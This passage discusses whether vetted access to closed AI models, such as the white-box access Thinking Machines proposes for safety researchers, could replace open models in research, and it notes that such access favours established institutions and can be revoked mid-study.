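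Vetted access to closed models could replace capable open models in some research, and it would let researchers study the strongest models, which are closed. Thinking Machines wants vetted safety researchers to have white-box access, which would allow them to study a model's internals and retrain it under controlled conditions. Current programmes offer much less and mostly serve cybersecurity. Even a generous programme would suit established institutions better than a hobbyist with an unusual idea, and the company could end a researcher's access halfway through a study, which it cannot do to someone who has downloaded a model.
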